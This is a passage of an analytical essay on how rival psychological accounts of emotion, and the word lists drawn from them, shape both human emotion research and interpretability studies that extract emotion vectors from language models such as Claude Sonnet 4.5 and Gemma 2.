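# Using disputed psychological categories to search for concepts in language models: the case of emotion

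## Rival accounts of emotion and how concepts are searched for in models

Large language models learn to predict the next word by training on enormous quantities of text. Interpretability researchers study how these models represent what they have learned, and often start by picking a human concept and looking for the internal numbers that correspond to it. They have searched for geography, dates, truth, pain and emotion this way. Such a search requires labeled texts, and the labels require a taxonomy, which is a set of categories or dimensions that someone has proposed for dividing the domain.

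Psychologists have proposed many taxonomies of emotion and agree on none, so a researcher who chooses a list of emotion words already favors some accounts over others. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compiled a list of 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", to study how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, started from the 27 emotion labels of GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human raters had labeled by emotion. A psychologist who believes in a handful of basic emotions would need about six words, while one who thinks of emotions as positions on scales of pleasantness and activation could do without categories.

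A pattern found in such a search may be the model's own division, a set of distinctions that organise its internal activity and behaviour whichever labels the researcher chose, or it may be an imposed division, which comes from the labels, texts or method and would change with them. Whether a model feels anything is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues study representations of emotion concepts and stress that these do not imply subjective experience.

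### Five accounts of emotion

English uses the word "anger" both for what a man feels when he learns that a colleague who has been taking credit for his work has won a promotion for it, and for what he feels when he reads that a court has jailed a stranger for a crime she did not commit. Sofroniew and colleagues used almost exactly the first story to test their measurements.

The basic-emotion view treats instances of the same emotion as members of one natural family. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) holds that evolution shaped a small number of separate emotions to deal with recurring life tasks. He discusses six (anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise) and allows that contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe may also qualify. Each family has a theme and variations. Ekman thinks the theme is a product of evolution and is present in every instance, while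 the variations reflect learning and the occasion. He and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, and in all of them the brows come down, the upper eyelid rises and the lip muscle tightens. He does not think the boundaries between families are fuzzy.

Faces also provide Ekman's strongest evidence. People in literate and preliterate cultures largely agree about which faces show anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, and Ekman writes that these findings forced him to give up his earlier belief that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions. The evidence for surprise is weaker, since people in only one of two preliterate cultures distinguished surprised faces from frightened ones. Critics mainly object that expressions of the same emotion vary widely and that observers rely on context to read them. For example, a close-up of Serena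 Williams's face can seem to show an entirely different emotion when the viewer sees the whole photograph, taken just after she beat her sister at the US Open. Ekman calls his article more a research agenda than a theory.

The dimensional account describes feelings by their positions on continuous dimensions instead of dividing them into separate kinds. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) places feelings around a circle with two axes, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is). Russell had 34 students group 28 words by similarity, then looked for the spatial arrangement that best reproduced their groupings. One dimension fitted badly, two fitted well, and a third added little. In another study, 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives described their feelings that day. Russell took the ratings for the 28 words, substituting near-synonyms for two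 of them, and computed their principal components, the directions along which a set of data varies most. The first two accounted for 45.8 per cent of the variation and the next three together for another 13.1 per cent.

"Angry" and "afraid" land almost side by side on Russell's circle, although few people would confuse being angry at a colleague with being afraid of him. The two words did separate when Russell kept five components and rotated them, with "angry" and "annoyed" forming one component and "afraid" joining "alarmed" and "astonished" in another. He argues that dimensions beyond valence and arousal, such as dominance, describe the causes or consequences of an emotion rather than the emotion itself. He thereby settles much of the dispute by definition. The circle also depends on his choice of words, which includes "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy". Many people would not call these emotions,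 and they help to fill the low-arousal side of the circle.

Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that two instances of anger need to share a signature in the body or the brain. *The Conceptual Act Theory* treats anger as a conceptual category whose instances each fit the situation at hand, and holds that the brain constructs all of them with general-purpose systems. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark for recognising emotion in synthetic faces, summarises the later version of her theory, in which people interpret bodily sensations through categories they have learned from their culture. The theory's unit of analysis is the single instance. A man may shout at his colleague, congratulate him coldly, or go home and lie awake, and all of these count as anger because he and others apply that concept to them. Constructionists do not conclude that grouping these instances together is arbitrary.

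Much of the case for this view is that researchers have looked for consistent biological signatures of each emotion and, constructionists argue, have not found them. In *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016), Barrett criticizes emotion science for using folk categories to search for the brain basis of emotion. Researchers who use a list of emotion words to search a language model are doing something similar. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* raises two objections to Barrett's theory. The first is that it gives a central role to sensing the body's internal state, despite evidence that bodily feedback does not produce emotion in this way. The second is that it leaves out rewards and punishments, which cause emotional states according to Edmund Rolls's rival theory.

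Appraisal theories describe emotions by how a person evaluates a situation. *EmoNet-Face* says Richard Lazarus stressed the situation's relevance to the person and the person's ability to cope with it. Ekman reports a compact version by Stein and Trabasso: in anger an agent causes the loss of a goal, in sadness someone fails to attain or keep a goal, and in fear someone expects to fail. These theories distinguish the two angers. Somebody is to blame in both, but the office worker has lost something of his own and can complain to his manager, while the newspaper reader has lost nothing himself and can do little.

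Some of the evidence comes from people's ratings of emotion words. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists a study by Fontaine and colleagues in which people rated such words in English, French or Indonesian on 68 scales. The ratings yielded four dimensions: valence, arousal, power and novelty. Power is a good candidate for what separates anger from fear. But because the raters were judging words, the result may show what "anger" means in these languages rather than what causes anger.

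Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner asked people what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), they report 27 varieties of experience that blend at the edges, such as anxiety into fear, fear into horror and horror into disgust. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses the data, 853 people took part. Some answered yes or no to 34 emotion categories, and others rated each clip on 14 scales such as valence and arousal. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) report that the category answers contained most of the information in the scales, while the scales left much of the category answers unexplained. Because the scales came partly from appraisal theories,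 this is evidence against appraisals as a complete description of emotion, and stronger evidence against Russell's two axes.

Other researchers have disputed the number 27. Barrett and colleagues argued in a published comment that the analysis favoured the categories the researchers had started with. Lin and colleagues report that two of them used the same videos with 28 rating scales and more common statistics, and found three dimensions. Cowen and Keltner reply that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data, and that ordinary factor analysis cannot detect when people report one category, such as awe, differently from all the others. They may well be right about the algorithm, but the yes-or-no answers could vary only along the 34 words on the form.

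### Looking inside a model

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in Choi and Weber's study, has 42 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. Researchers usually average these activations over a whole passage. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over each of their stories from the fiftieth token on, by which point the emotion should have become apparent.

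An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving along it means more or less of the concept. The usual recipe for finding the direction is a difference of means:

*emotion vector for "angry" = average activation over texts labelled "angry" − average activation over texts with all labels*

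The subtraction removes what all the texts have in common, such as being short stories in English. The researcher then measures how strongly "angry" is present in a new text by projecting the text's activation onto the "angry" vector. This method produces vectors for any set of labels. Someone who labelled stories by the day of the week they are set on would get seven vectors, but would still have to show that the model uses them.

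A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Choi and Weber asked each model to name the emotion in a Reddit comment, kept the comments it got right, and trained one probe for every pair of emotions. If a probe could easily distinguish two emotions in comments left out of its training, they counted those emotions as far apart. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the researcher's label, though the model may not use that information.

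Sparse autoencoders do without labels during training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes in a model's activations and learns to rebuild each one as a sum of a few features out of a large stock:

*activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Each *d* is a direction the network has learned, each *f* is the strength of that feature in the text, and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one activation. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts in which each is active. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) credits Templeton and colleagues (2024) with finding thousands of interpretable features with emotional, social and moral content in this way. Researchers bring human categories back in when they name the features, because they have to decide, for example, whether a feature active in both complaint letters and court reports is "anger" or "grievance".

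Vectors, probes and features come from observing a model. In steering, the researcher intervenes, adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

*new activation = old activation + strength × vector*

If adding a direction changes the output in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "hostile" vector at the words describing certain activities, the model's preference for those activities fell by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. This kind of effect is much stronger evidence that the model uses a direction than a successful probe is, but it doesn't establish that "hostile" is the best description of the vector.

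### What each account would lead one to expect

Suppose a researcher collects stories about anger at colleagues, anger at injustice, and fear, none of which names the emotion, and records a model's activations for each. If the model's concepts follow Ekman's families, the activations for both kinds of anger story should form one group, separate from those for the fear stories. If they follow Russell's circle, the activations should spread over a continuous space with few dimensions, with no clear gap between anger and fear, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

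On Barrett's account, we would expect stories about anger to cluster much more loosely. A story about a colleague taking credit for someone's work might lie nearer to a story about envy in the same office than to one about a wrongful conviction, and the two anger stories would be linked mainly by the word people use for both emotions. This expectation is the hardest to test because almost any amount of variety is compatible with it. If appraisals determined the arrangement, stories would be grouped by who caused the harm, who suffered it and whether anyone can put it right, rather than by emotion word. Cowen and Keltner's findings suggest many distinct directions with gradual transitions between them, so the stories about wrongful convictions might range from anger towards sadness or disgust.

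These accounts are more compatible than the disputes between their defenders suggest. Lin and colleagues point out that sorting the points of a continuous space into clusters does not contradict the dimensions. Choi and Weber found both that positive emotions such as joy, love and gratitude lay close together and that the overall layout resembled a map of valence and arousal. A plot in which "angry" sits in a neat cluster is therefore little help in deciding between Ekman and Russell.

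A further complication is that the model has learned from writing, and people write with everyday emotion words and arrange their stories to suit them. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that a model would pick this up because a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a program that predicts text does better if it represents which of the two is writing. It will learn the category "anger" if that category helps to predict what people write. The text would contain the category whether people have it because evolution gave them a distinct emotion, as Ekman thinks, or because their culture taught them to group varied episodes under one name, as Barrett thinks.

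Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows how much of the category lies in word use alone. He took short stories about twelve emotions, written under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, and represented each story by averaging fixed vectors for its words. These vectors record only which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, and averaging them discards word order. Given one story about the target emotion and one about another, the method still scored the right story higher about 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Barenholtz treats this as a lower bound. Language models do better on several of the tests he ran, and his comparison does not address the steering results. But a story about anger uses different vocabulary from a story about grief, and a model could separate the two on that basis even if no account of emotion were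 true of people.

The same goes for the dimensional account. Russell obtained his circle largely by asking people to sort words, and Choi and Weber compared their models with human ratings of words for valence and arousal. When a model matches those ratings, it has learned something about how English speakers relate emotion words to one another. Lin and colleagues warn that psychologists often confuse people's experience of emotion with their concepts of it, and a language model can offer evidence only about the concepts. Failure to find a clean category in a model would not refute Ekman either, because he expects everyday language to match the basic emotions imperfectly.

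Finding "anger" in a model does not settle the dispute about human emotions. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* suggests that work on Claude could help explain what emotions do for people, while Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. Studying what a concept does inside a model might conceivably suggest a hypothesis about people, but evidence for it would have to come from people.

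### Three ways a taxonomy can mislead a search

A taxonomy can miss distinctions it has no word for. Lin and colleagues note that having participants rate things with words the experimenter has chosen "immediately limits the dimensions that can be discovered". For example, *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes how Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model had separate representations for the emotion of the current speaker and that of the other person in the conversation. No list of emotion words, however long, contains that distinction, and the researchers had to look for it separately.

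A taxonomy can also merge things that the model treats differently, or split things that it treats alike. If every angry story goes into one average, the vector for "angry" combines anger in the office with anger in the courtroom, and the vector alone doesn't show that they were combined. A single category could also cover both losses that the speaker can put right and losses that nobody can, though the model might respond to the two quite differently. A list that includes both "angry" and "annoyed" yields two vectors even if the model treats them as one thing at two strengths, in which case the small difference between the vectors may reflect little more than the kinds of story that each word brings to mind.

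A taxonomy used to guide a search can also appear to be its discovery. Choi and Weber looked for valence and arousal in language models and found them. In earlier work they cite, Tak and colleagues found emotion representations consistent with appraisal theory, and Zhao and colleagues found that models' outputs arrange emotions in a hierarchy resembling Robert Plutchik's wheel, a diagram of eight primary emotions and their blends. All three teams may be right, since a space with thousands of dimensions can hold several arrangements at once. But the three taxonomies cannot each be the only way models divide emotion, and a good match with one does not show how well another would fit. Choi and Weber compared their layout with 2,000 random shufflings of the emotion labels, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the match but does not test valence and arousal against a rival taxonomy.

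## How assumed categories shaped findings in human emotion research

Long before anyone looked for emotions in a language model, psychologists were arguing about how much a list of emotion words contributes to a finding. The argument began with experiments that usually asked people to look at a photograph of a posed facial expression and choose the emotion from a short list of words. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) tallies results from 21 literate countries, where people chose among six to ten words. A majority picked the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18.

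### Choosing an emotion from a list

James Russell, who had proposed the circle of valence and arousal, objected in a 1994 review that the list might be creating some of this agreement. If "frustrated" is not on the list, people who would have said it have to choose the nearest word, and many will choose the same one. Russell had already tested this with a face that Matsumoto and Ekman presented as angry. A majority called it contempt when choosing from one list, disgust from another, and frustration from a third. When the list offered both "anger" and "frustration", only about one person in eight chose "anger".

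Ekman answers that if the words were as unrelated to the faces as nonsense syllables, people would have disagreed about which to choose. That is true, but Russell's argument doesn't require the words to be meaningless. "Angry" may fit a face better than the other words on the list even if it isn't the word most people would have used without one.

Ekman's better argument comes from studies in which people answered in their own words. Russell himself ran one with two colleagues, showing photographs to English-speaking Canadians, Greeks and Japanese. Across six emotions and three groups, the most common answer was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the frightened face, which the Japanese most often called surprised. A supplied list of answers cannot explain this agreement. But the most common answer need not be a majority answer, and researchers still have to decide whether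 "annoyed" and "furious" count as the same answer. Ekman acknowledges that two other free-choice studies include little information about how the researchers made such decisions.

*The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions* describes a compromise that also let people answer that none of the terms was correct. Agreement stayed above chance, and people used the extra option when they saw an unfamiliar expression. Adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern of agreement. The researchers concede that the original format may have been prone to artificial agreement. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) go further and write that questions about forced choice "have been answered".

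*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) compared people who had heard a list of emotion words with people who had not. The experimenters gave visitors at a Boston museum and Himba people in two remote Namibian villages 36 photographs of six people, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Half of each group sorted the photographs into piles by feeling, with no further guidance. The other half first heard six words in their own language, including those for "anger" and "fear", and the experimenters repeated the words while participants sorted.

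The Americans tended to put sad and disgusted faces together when they sorted without the emotion words, but their piles matched all six categories when they had the words. Even with the words, the Himba formed clear, separate groups only for the smiling and wide-eyed faces. Himba participants who sorted freely also tended to describe their piles by actions, such as laughing or looking at something, while Americans named emotions.

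The words made less difference than the study's abstract suggests. Gendron and colleagues scored how consistently people put faces from the same category together. Hearing the words raised the average from 54.2 to 58.6 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067). The difference between Americans (67.1 per cent) and Himba (49.6 per cent) was much larger. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two groups sort faces differently than that hearing a list of words makes people agree on how to sort them. Although Gendron and colleagues are critics of the six categories, they also chose to report six clusters, partly "for theoretical reasons", because the photographs showed six kinds of expression.

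The two sides still disagree about other groups and other signals. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal recognition among the Hadza of Tanzania. Gendron et al. (2015) found that Himba listeners could tell positive from negative sounds in recorded voices but did not recognise the supposedly universal categories. Sauter, Ekman and colleagues replied that a reanalysis of their own Himba recordings ruled out valence as the explanation. Russell's *Facial expressions of emotion* lists what both sides accept, including "minimal universality", the view that people everywhere can infer at least something from a face.

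### Scanning brains with 34 emotion words

Researchers who use brain scans still have to decide what to compare the scans with, even though the person in the scanner needn't choose an emotion word. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional*, used the video clips and ratings from Cowen and Keltner's study of 27 emotions. Five people watched 2,181 of the clips, without sound, while a scanner tracked blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. For each person, the scanner recorded separate signals from about a million voxels, which are small cubes of brain. The emotion ratings came from other people, who had watched the clips earlier and scored them on 34 emotion words and on 14 scales such as valence, arousal and fairness.

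Horikawa and colleagues then trained a program to predict a clip's ratings from the brain activity of someone watching it, and used the predictions to guess which of two clips the person had seen. Guesses based on the 34 emotion words were right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for the 14 scales and 50 per cent for chance. Because the longer list had an advantage, they also tried 14 emotion words picked at random. Those guesses were right 75.4 per cent of the time, still more often than guesses based on the scales.

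Horikawa and colleagues also predicted brain activity from the ratings. The emotion words predicted activity in 73 per cent more voxels than the scales did. Adding the scales to the words increased the number of predictable voxels by only 1.8 per cent, while adding the words to the scales increased it by 75.9 per cent. Comparing two taxonomies in this way is much more informative than testing whether emotion ratings predict anything at all, but it doesn't establish what the voxels respond to. Horikawa and colleagues allow that some regions may represent a clip's potential to evoke an emotion, such as the awe one expects from a landscape, rather than the emotion itself.

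In the remaining analysis, Horikawa and colleagues looked for groups in the brain activity. For each person, they kept the voxels that the emotion words or the scales predicted best, and used k-means clustering to divide the clips into 27 clusters by the activity they evoked. For each emotion, they then counted how many clusters the 109 highest-scoring clips fell into. Clips that scored high on disgust, entrancement or sexual desire tended to fall into a few clusters, whereas clips that scored high on a scale such as arousal were spread over many. They concluded that brain activity has clusters corresponding to particular emotions, with gradual transitions between some of them.

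### What the clustering took for granted

The k-means step did not use the emotion ratings, but Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* that three choices made before or after the clustering favoured the 34 emotion categories.

People had scored each emotion from 0 to 100, but the researchers simplified the ratings by turning every score above zero into a one before averaging across raters. Mild amusement and helpless laughter therefore counted the same. The averaging also hid disagreement. If half the raters find a clip funny and the other half feel nothing, the clip gets a score of 0.5 for amusement, even though each rater's converted score was either zero or one.

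Another choice was to select voxels whose responses the ratings had already predicted well. The clustering therefore excluded any part of the brain that responded to the clips in a way no rating captured.

The researchers also fixed the number of clusters at 27 for every participant because Cowen and Keltner had reported 27 kinds of experience. K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher specifies, so the analysis could not have shown that one person's brain activity fell into 12 groups and another's into 20.

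Westlin and colleagues call findings obtained this way theory-laden observations. A study's assumptions limit what researchers can find, and the findings then appear to support those assumptions. This can happen without anyone cheating, and every step may look like good practice. Selecting voxels, for example, was a reasonable way to focus on activity related to emotion.

The original study partly guarded against each objection. Horikawa and colleagues report similar results with other numbers of clusters. Westlin and colleagues note that these numbers were 15 and 50, and that supplementary analyses used the full 0–100 scores. The study also used the 14 scales to choose voxels, so the selection did not favour the emotion words alone. But none of these checks allowed the number of clusters to differ between people or included voxels that no rating predicted.

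### The reanalysis

Westlin and colleagues reanalysed the scans without these constraints. They reduced each person's whole-brain data to 279 principal components, which kept at least 95 per cent of the variation. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clouds. They tested models with up to 30 clouds and chose the number using a formula that balances closeness of fit against the number of clouds. This gave between 11 and 14 clouds, depending on the person.

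The clusters barely matched the emotion words. On a scale from 0, where a clip's cluster and its rating are independent, to 1, where they are completely dependent, the average was 0.014. The clips in different people's clusters overlapped by only 7.3 per cent on average, even though everyone had watched the same videos. Westlin and colleagues conclude that each person's brain activity was reliably organised, but in a way particular to that person.

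The overlap figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. They calculated the overlap between two clusters as

*overlap = 2 × clips in both clusters ÷ (clips in cluster A + clips in cluster B)*

and averaged it over all pairs of clusters from different people. Suppose that two people each have 12 clusters of equal size. If their clusters are identical, 12 of the 144 pairs overlap completely and the other 132 not at all, so the average is 12/144, or 8.3 per cent. If their clusters are entirely unrelated, every pair overlaps by about a twelfth, and the average is again 8.3 per cent. An average of about 7 per cent therefore cannot tell us whether people's brains organised the clips alike.

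The spread of the overlaps is more useful. In this example, identical clusters would give a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, and unrelated clusters about 2. Westlin and colleagues report 7.8, and some pairs of clusters shared more than 40 per cent of their clips. Unequal cluster sizes would also widen the spread, but the five people probably had something in common.

A similar problem affects the evidence that the clusters were reliable. Westlin and colleagues refitted each person's model ten times and compared the results with the Rand index, the proportion of pairs of clips on which two clusterings agree about whether the clips belong together. The average was 0.85 out of 1. They cite Rand's original index, which has no correction for chance, and two unrelated divisions into 12 equal clusters would already agree on

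*(1/12)² + (11/12)² ≈ 0.85*

of the pairs. Some of the apparent differences between people may therefore be differences between one fit and the next.

It is also unclear what the clusters represent. Their average match was 0.002 with the 14 affective scales and 0.026 with 73 descriptions of what the clips showed. So the reanalysis doesn't support replacing the emotion words with valence and arousal, or with appraisals. The clusters matched the scanning session better than any of these, at 0.19, although Westlin and colleagues used a different formula for that comparison. If the clusters depend more on the day someone watched a clip than on anything in the clip, they may largely reflect changes in the scanner, or in how the person was lying or feeling that day.

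A researcher who keeps only the voxels that emotion ratings predict has partly assumed the answer. Keeping the whole brain avoids this but includes all its other activity, and emotion could easily be too small a part of that activity to form clusters. I expect the same difficulty wherever emotion accounts for a small share of the total variation.

The reanalysis also relied on averaged ratings. Its 0–100 scores came from other people, because the five people in the scanner had not rated the clips. Horikawa and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and Westlin and colleagues list it as a limitation of the data. A poor match with the ratings could mean that brain activity does not correspond to the emotion words, or just that the people in the scanner felt something different from the raters. Westlin and colleagues also re-examined only the clustering, not the two analyses in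 which emotion words predicted brain activity better than scales did.

### Recovering labels without finding clusters

Barrett, Westlin and others had earlier made a broader comparison in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*. They applied both kinds of method to three existing datasets. Supervised methods learn from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones, while unsupervised methods look for groups in the data without using labels.

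| Data | Supervised: predicting the emotion label | Unsupervised: clusters found without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people imagining happy, sad and frightening scenes | 46% correct (chance 33%) | One cluster for eight people, two for six, three for two, with no clear match to the emotions |
| Heart measurements from 46 people in daily life, with labels in their own words | 47% correct for each person's three commonest words, significantly better than with shuffled labels | Different numbers for different people, with no one-to-one match to the words |
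| Average ratings of video clips on 14 scales | 47% correct for nine emotions (chance 11%) | Three clusters, each mixing several emotions |

Classifiers recovered the emotion labels every time, but clustering never produced groups that matched them. The researchers offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is correct. Emotion categories may be real but affect the measurements only weakly, so that a method trained on labels can detect them and a clustering method cannot. Or each category may be a collection of varied instances, in which case a classifier could succeed by using whatever the instances in a particular experiment happened to share.

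They tested whether their clustering of brain scans could find categories that were present by making artificial scans with three built-in categories. The method recovered these better than chance even with a great deal of noise, which makes it less likely that the method was too weak to find categories. However, real scans contain other patterns besides random noise, and a strong pattern can easily hide a faint one.

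The people whose hearts were measured labeled their own emotions, so the mismatch cannot come from using other people's ratings. The heart measurements are therefore the best evidence of the three that everyday emotion words do not match the groupings in bodily states. The classifier still did better than it would have with meaningless labels, so the words had some relation to the measurements. A probe trained on a language model is also supervised, and it too can succeed whether or not the model's activations form groups that match the labels.

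### Some structure and a particular structure

Cowen and Keltner's defence of their count of 27 categories depends on their choice of statistical method. The researchers who compared supervised and unsupervised methods reanalysed the emotion-word ratings behind that count, and their results varied with the method. With one method, they found no smaller set of categories that could replace the 34 words. Another pointed to five components, although other rules for choosing the number of components gave more.

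Later studies of the same or similar material report different numbers of dimensions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which applies Cowen and Keltner's general approach to 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, reports 21 dimensions of experience across Japan, the United States and Western Europe. It also reports "massive individual differences in experience", so a researcher can favour a large set of emotions and still accept that people vary greatly. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, a study of people watching films, uses brain activity to reduce 46 rated emotions to eight main dimensions. It finds that this activity is consistent across individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person's brain organises emotion in its own way.

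Some of these figures count clusters and others count dimensions, so they do not all contradict one another. But nearly all of the analyses would pass a test of whether the data have any structure, so passing it does not favor 27 categories over 21 dimensions or eight.

Gendron and colleagues make the same point about faces. People in two cultures could agree about expressions more often than chance without both recognising anger, fear and disgust, because they might notice only whether a face looks pleasant or agitated. In the study's photographs, the smiling faces were the only positive ones and the frightened faces were the most agitated. The Himba participants sorted these two groups most clearly, which they could have done either by recognising the emotions or by noticing only pleasantness and agitation.

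The point applies equally to Barrett's side of the argument. Westlin and colleagues take the differences between people's clusters as support for the view that instances of an emotion vary with the person and the situation. They had predicted these differences, but unstable clusters or changes between scanning sessions would produce them too. They recommend that researchers test theories against one another instead of against the absence of structure, and analyse the same data in several ways. Horikawa and colleagues did some of this when they compared emotion words with scales, but they compared only those two options, and a different list of 34 words might have done as well as theirs. Choi and Weber's shuffling test on language models also leaves open whether a different list would do as well.

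## How a list of emotion words becomes a set of directions

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about each of 171 emotion words. They recorded the model's activations while it processed the stories, and turned the activations for each word into a single direction. The word list was therefore used to produce the material, whereas psychologists who give people a list of emotion words use faces or videos that exist independently of the list.

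### From words to vectors

Like Russell's list, this one includes "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy". It also has "lazy", "stubborn" and "kind", which most people would call traits. Some emotions have many more words than others. Fear has at least six ("afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified", "panicked" and "horrified"), while gratitude has two.

Sofroniew and colleagues paired every word with each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or an employee who has to train a replacement. Claude wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every pair, which made 1,200 stories per word and 205,200 in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said, thought and felt in the body. To check the stories, they read a random sample of ten for each of 30 emotions.

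Using the same topics for every word was a good decision, because angry and joyful stories are then equally likely to involve a fence, and the fence cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from another. But the topics also limit the kinds of anger in the stories. Nearly all of them concern something that happens to the character or to people close by, and none is plainly about an injustice to a stranger. The "angry" vector must therefore come mostly from situations like a colleague taking the credit, and hardly at all from ones like reading about a wrongful conviction.

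The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over that word's 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all 171 words. They did this at every layer, but most of their results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores on these vectors. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that accounted for half the variation in activations on them, and removed those components from every emotion vector:

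*cleaned v = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …*

Each *u* is a principal component with length 1, and *v·u* is how far the emotion vector *v* extends along it. The main findings were the same without this step.

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on six versions of Google's Gemma 2. Hollowell generated new stories because Anthropic had not released the originals. Hollowell thinks the components that the procedure removes probably reflect word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain. If anger overlaps with something that also varies in ordinary conversation, such as bluntness, removing these components will also remove the overlapping part from the anger direction.

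### A worked example

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and a researcher had stories about only joy, anger and sadness. The average activations for the joy, anger and sadness stories are (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). Their mean is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing.

Researchers usually compare vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For anger and sadness it is

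*[(−2)(−2) + (3)(−3)] ÷ (√13 × √13) = −5/13 ≈ −0.38*

The researcher now adds fear, with an average activation of (−4, 4). The mean moves to (−1, 1), and every vector changes.

| Label | Average activation | Vector with three words | Vector with four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (5, −1) |
| Anger | (−2, 3) | (−2, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| Sadness | (−2, −3) | (−2, −3) | (−1, −4) |
| Fear | (−4, 4) | | (−3, 3) |

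The cosine between anger and sadness is now

*[(−1)(−1) + (2)(−4)] ÷ (√5 × √17) ≈ −0.76*

Anger and sadness have become much more like opposites, although neither the model nor the stories about them have changed.

The balance of the list matters more than one extra word, which would make very little difference to a list of 171. If the researcher in the example had used six words for fear, all with the same average activation, the mean would have moved to about (−2.7, 2.7), and the cosine between joy and anger would have gone from −0.55 to 0.66. The researcher might then have reported that the model represents anger as similar to joy, when the similarity arose because English has many words for fear. The distortion is presumably milder in a long and varied list, but the mean still shifts towards the emotions the list names most often.

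The method also produces a vector for categories that nobody believes in. Suppose every story about joy or fear is labeled "joy or fear". With all four emotions in the data, the average activation for this category is (0, 2) and its vector is (1, 1). Stories in the category even score higher on this vector than other stories, with an average of 1.4 compared with −1.4. Someone who checked each emotion separately might become suspicious, because fear stories score 0, lower than anger stories at 0.7. With thousands of dimensions, there may be no such warning. For example, if each of the four emotions had its own dimension, the "joy or fear" vector would rank both joy and fear above anger and sadness.

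Finding an "angry" vector is therefore no evidence that the model divides emotion in that way. Sofroniew and colleagues note that similar methods could extract many other concepts, and they do not claim that emotion concepts have "unique status" or are represented more strongly than concepts such as hunger or physical soreness.

The same emotion words can produce different directions when the texts differ. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, and found separate representations for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person. For any given emotion, the two directions were nearly at right angles. The vectors from the stories were closer to those for the person speaking. The emotions had much the same arrangement relative to one another in both sets, so mapping the emotions would have done little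 to reveal that there were two sets.

### What the average leaves out

In the worked example, anger's average is (−2, 3). Its vector would be the same whether all 1,200 stories lay close to that point or 600 stories about colleagues lay at (−5, 3) and 600 about injustice lay at (1, 3).

The researchers average out the variation within each emotion before they compare emotions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare Ekman with Barrett, because they disagree about that variation.

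With 1,200 stories per emotion, the averages would be precise even if the individual stories were widely scattered. When Hollowell resampled the stories 1,000 times, the share of variation along the first principal component moved by only about 0.1 percentage points. This shows that the averages are precise, but not that the stories for each emotion are similar. Reporting the spread within each word would be more informative, as would computing a separate "angry" vector for each topic and measuring how closely the vectors agree. Both need only activations that the researchers have already recorded.

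### Checking what the vectors mean

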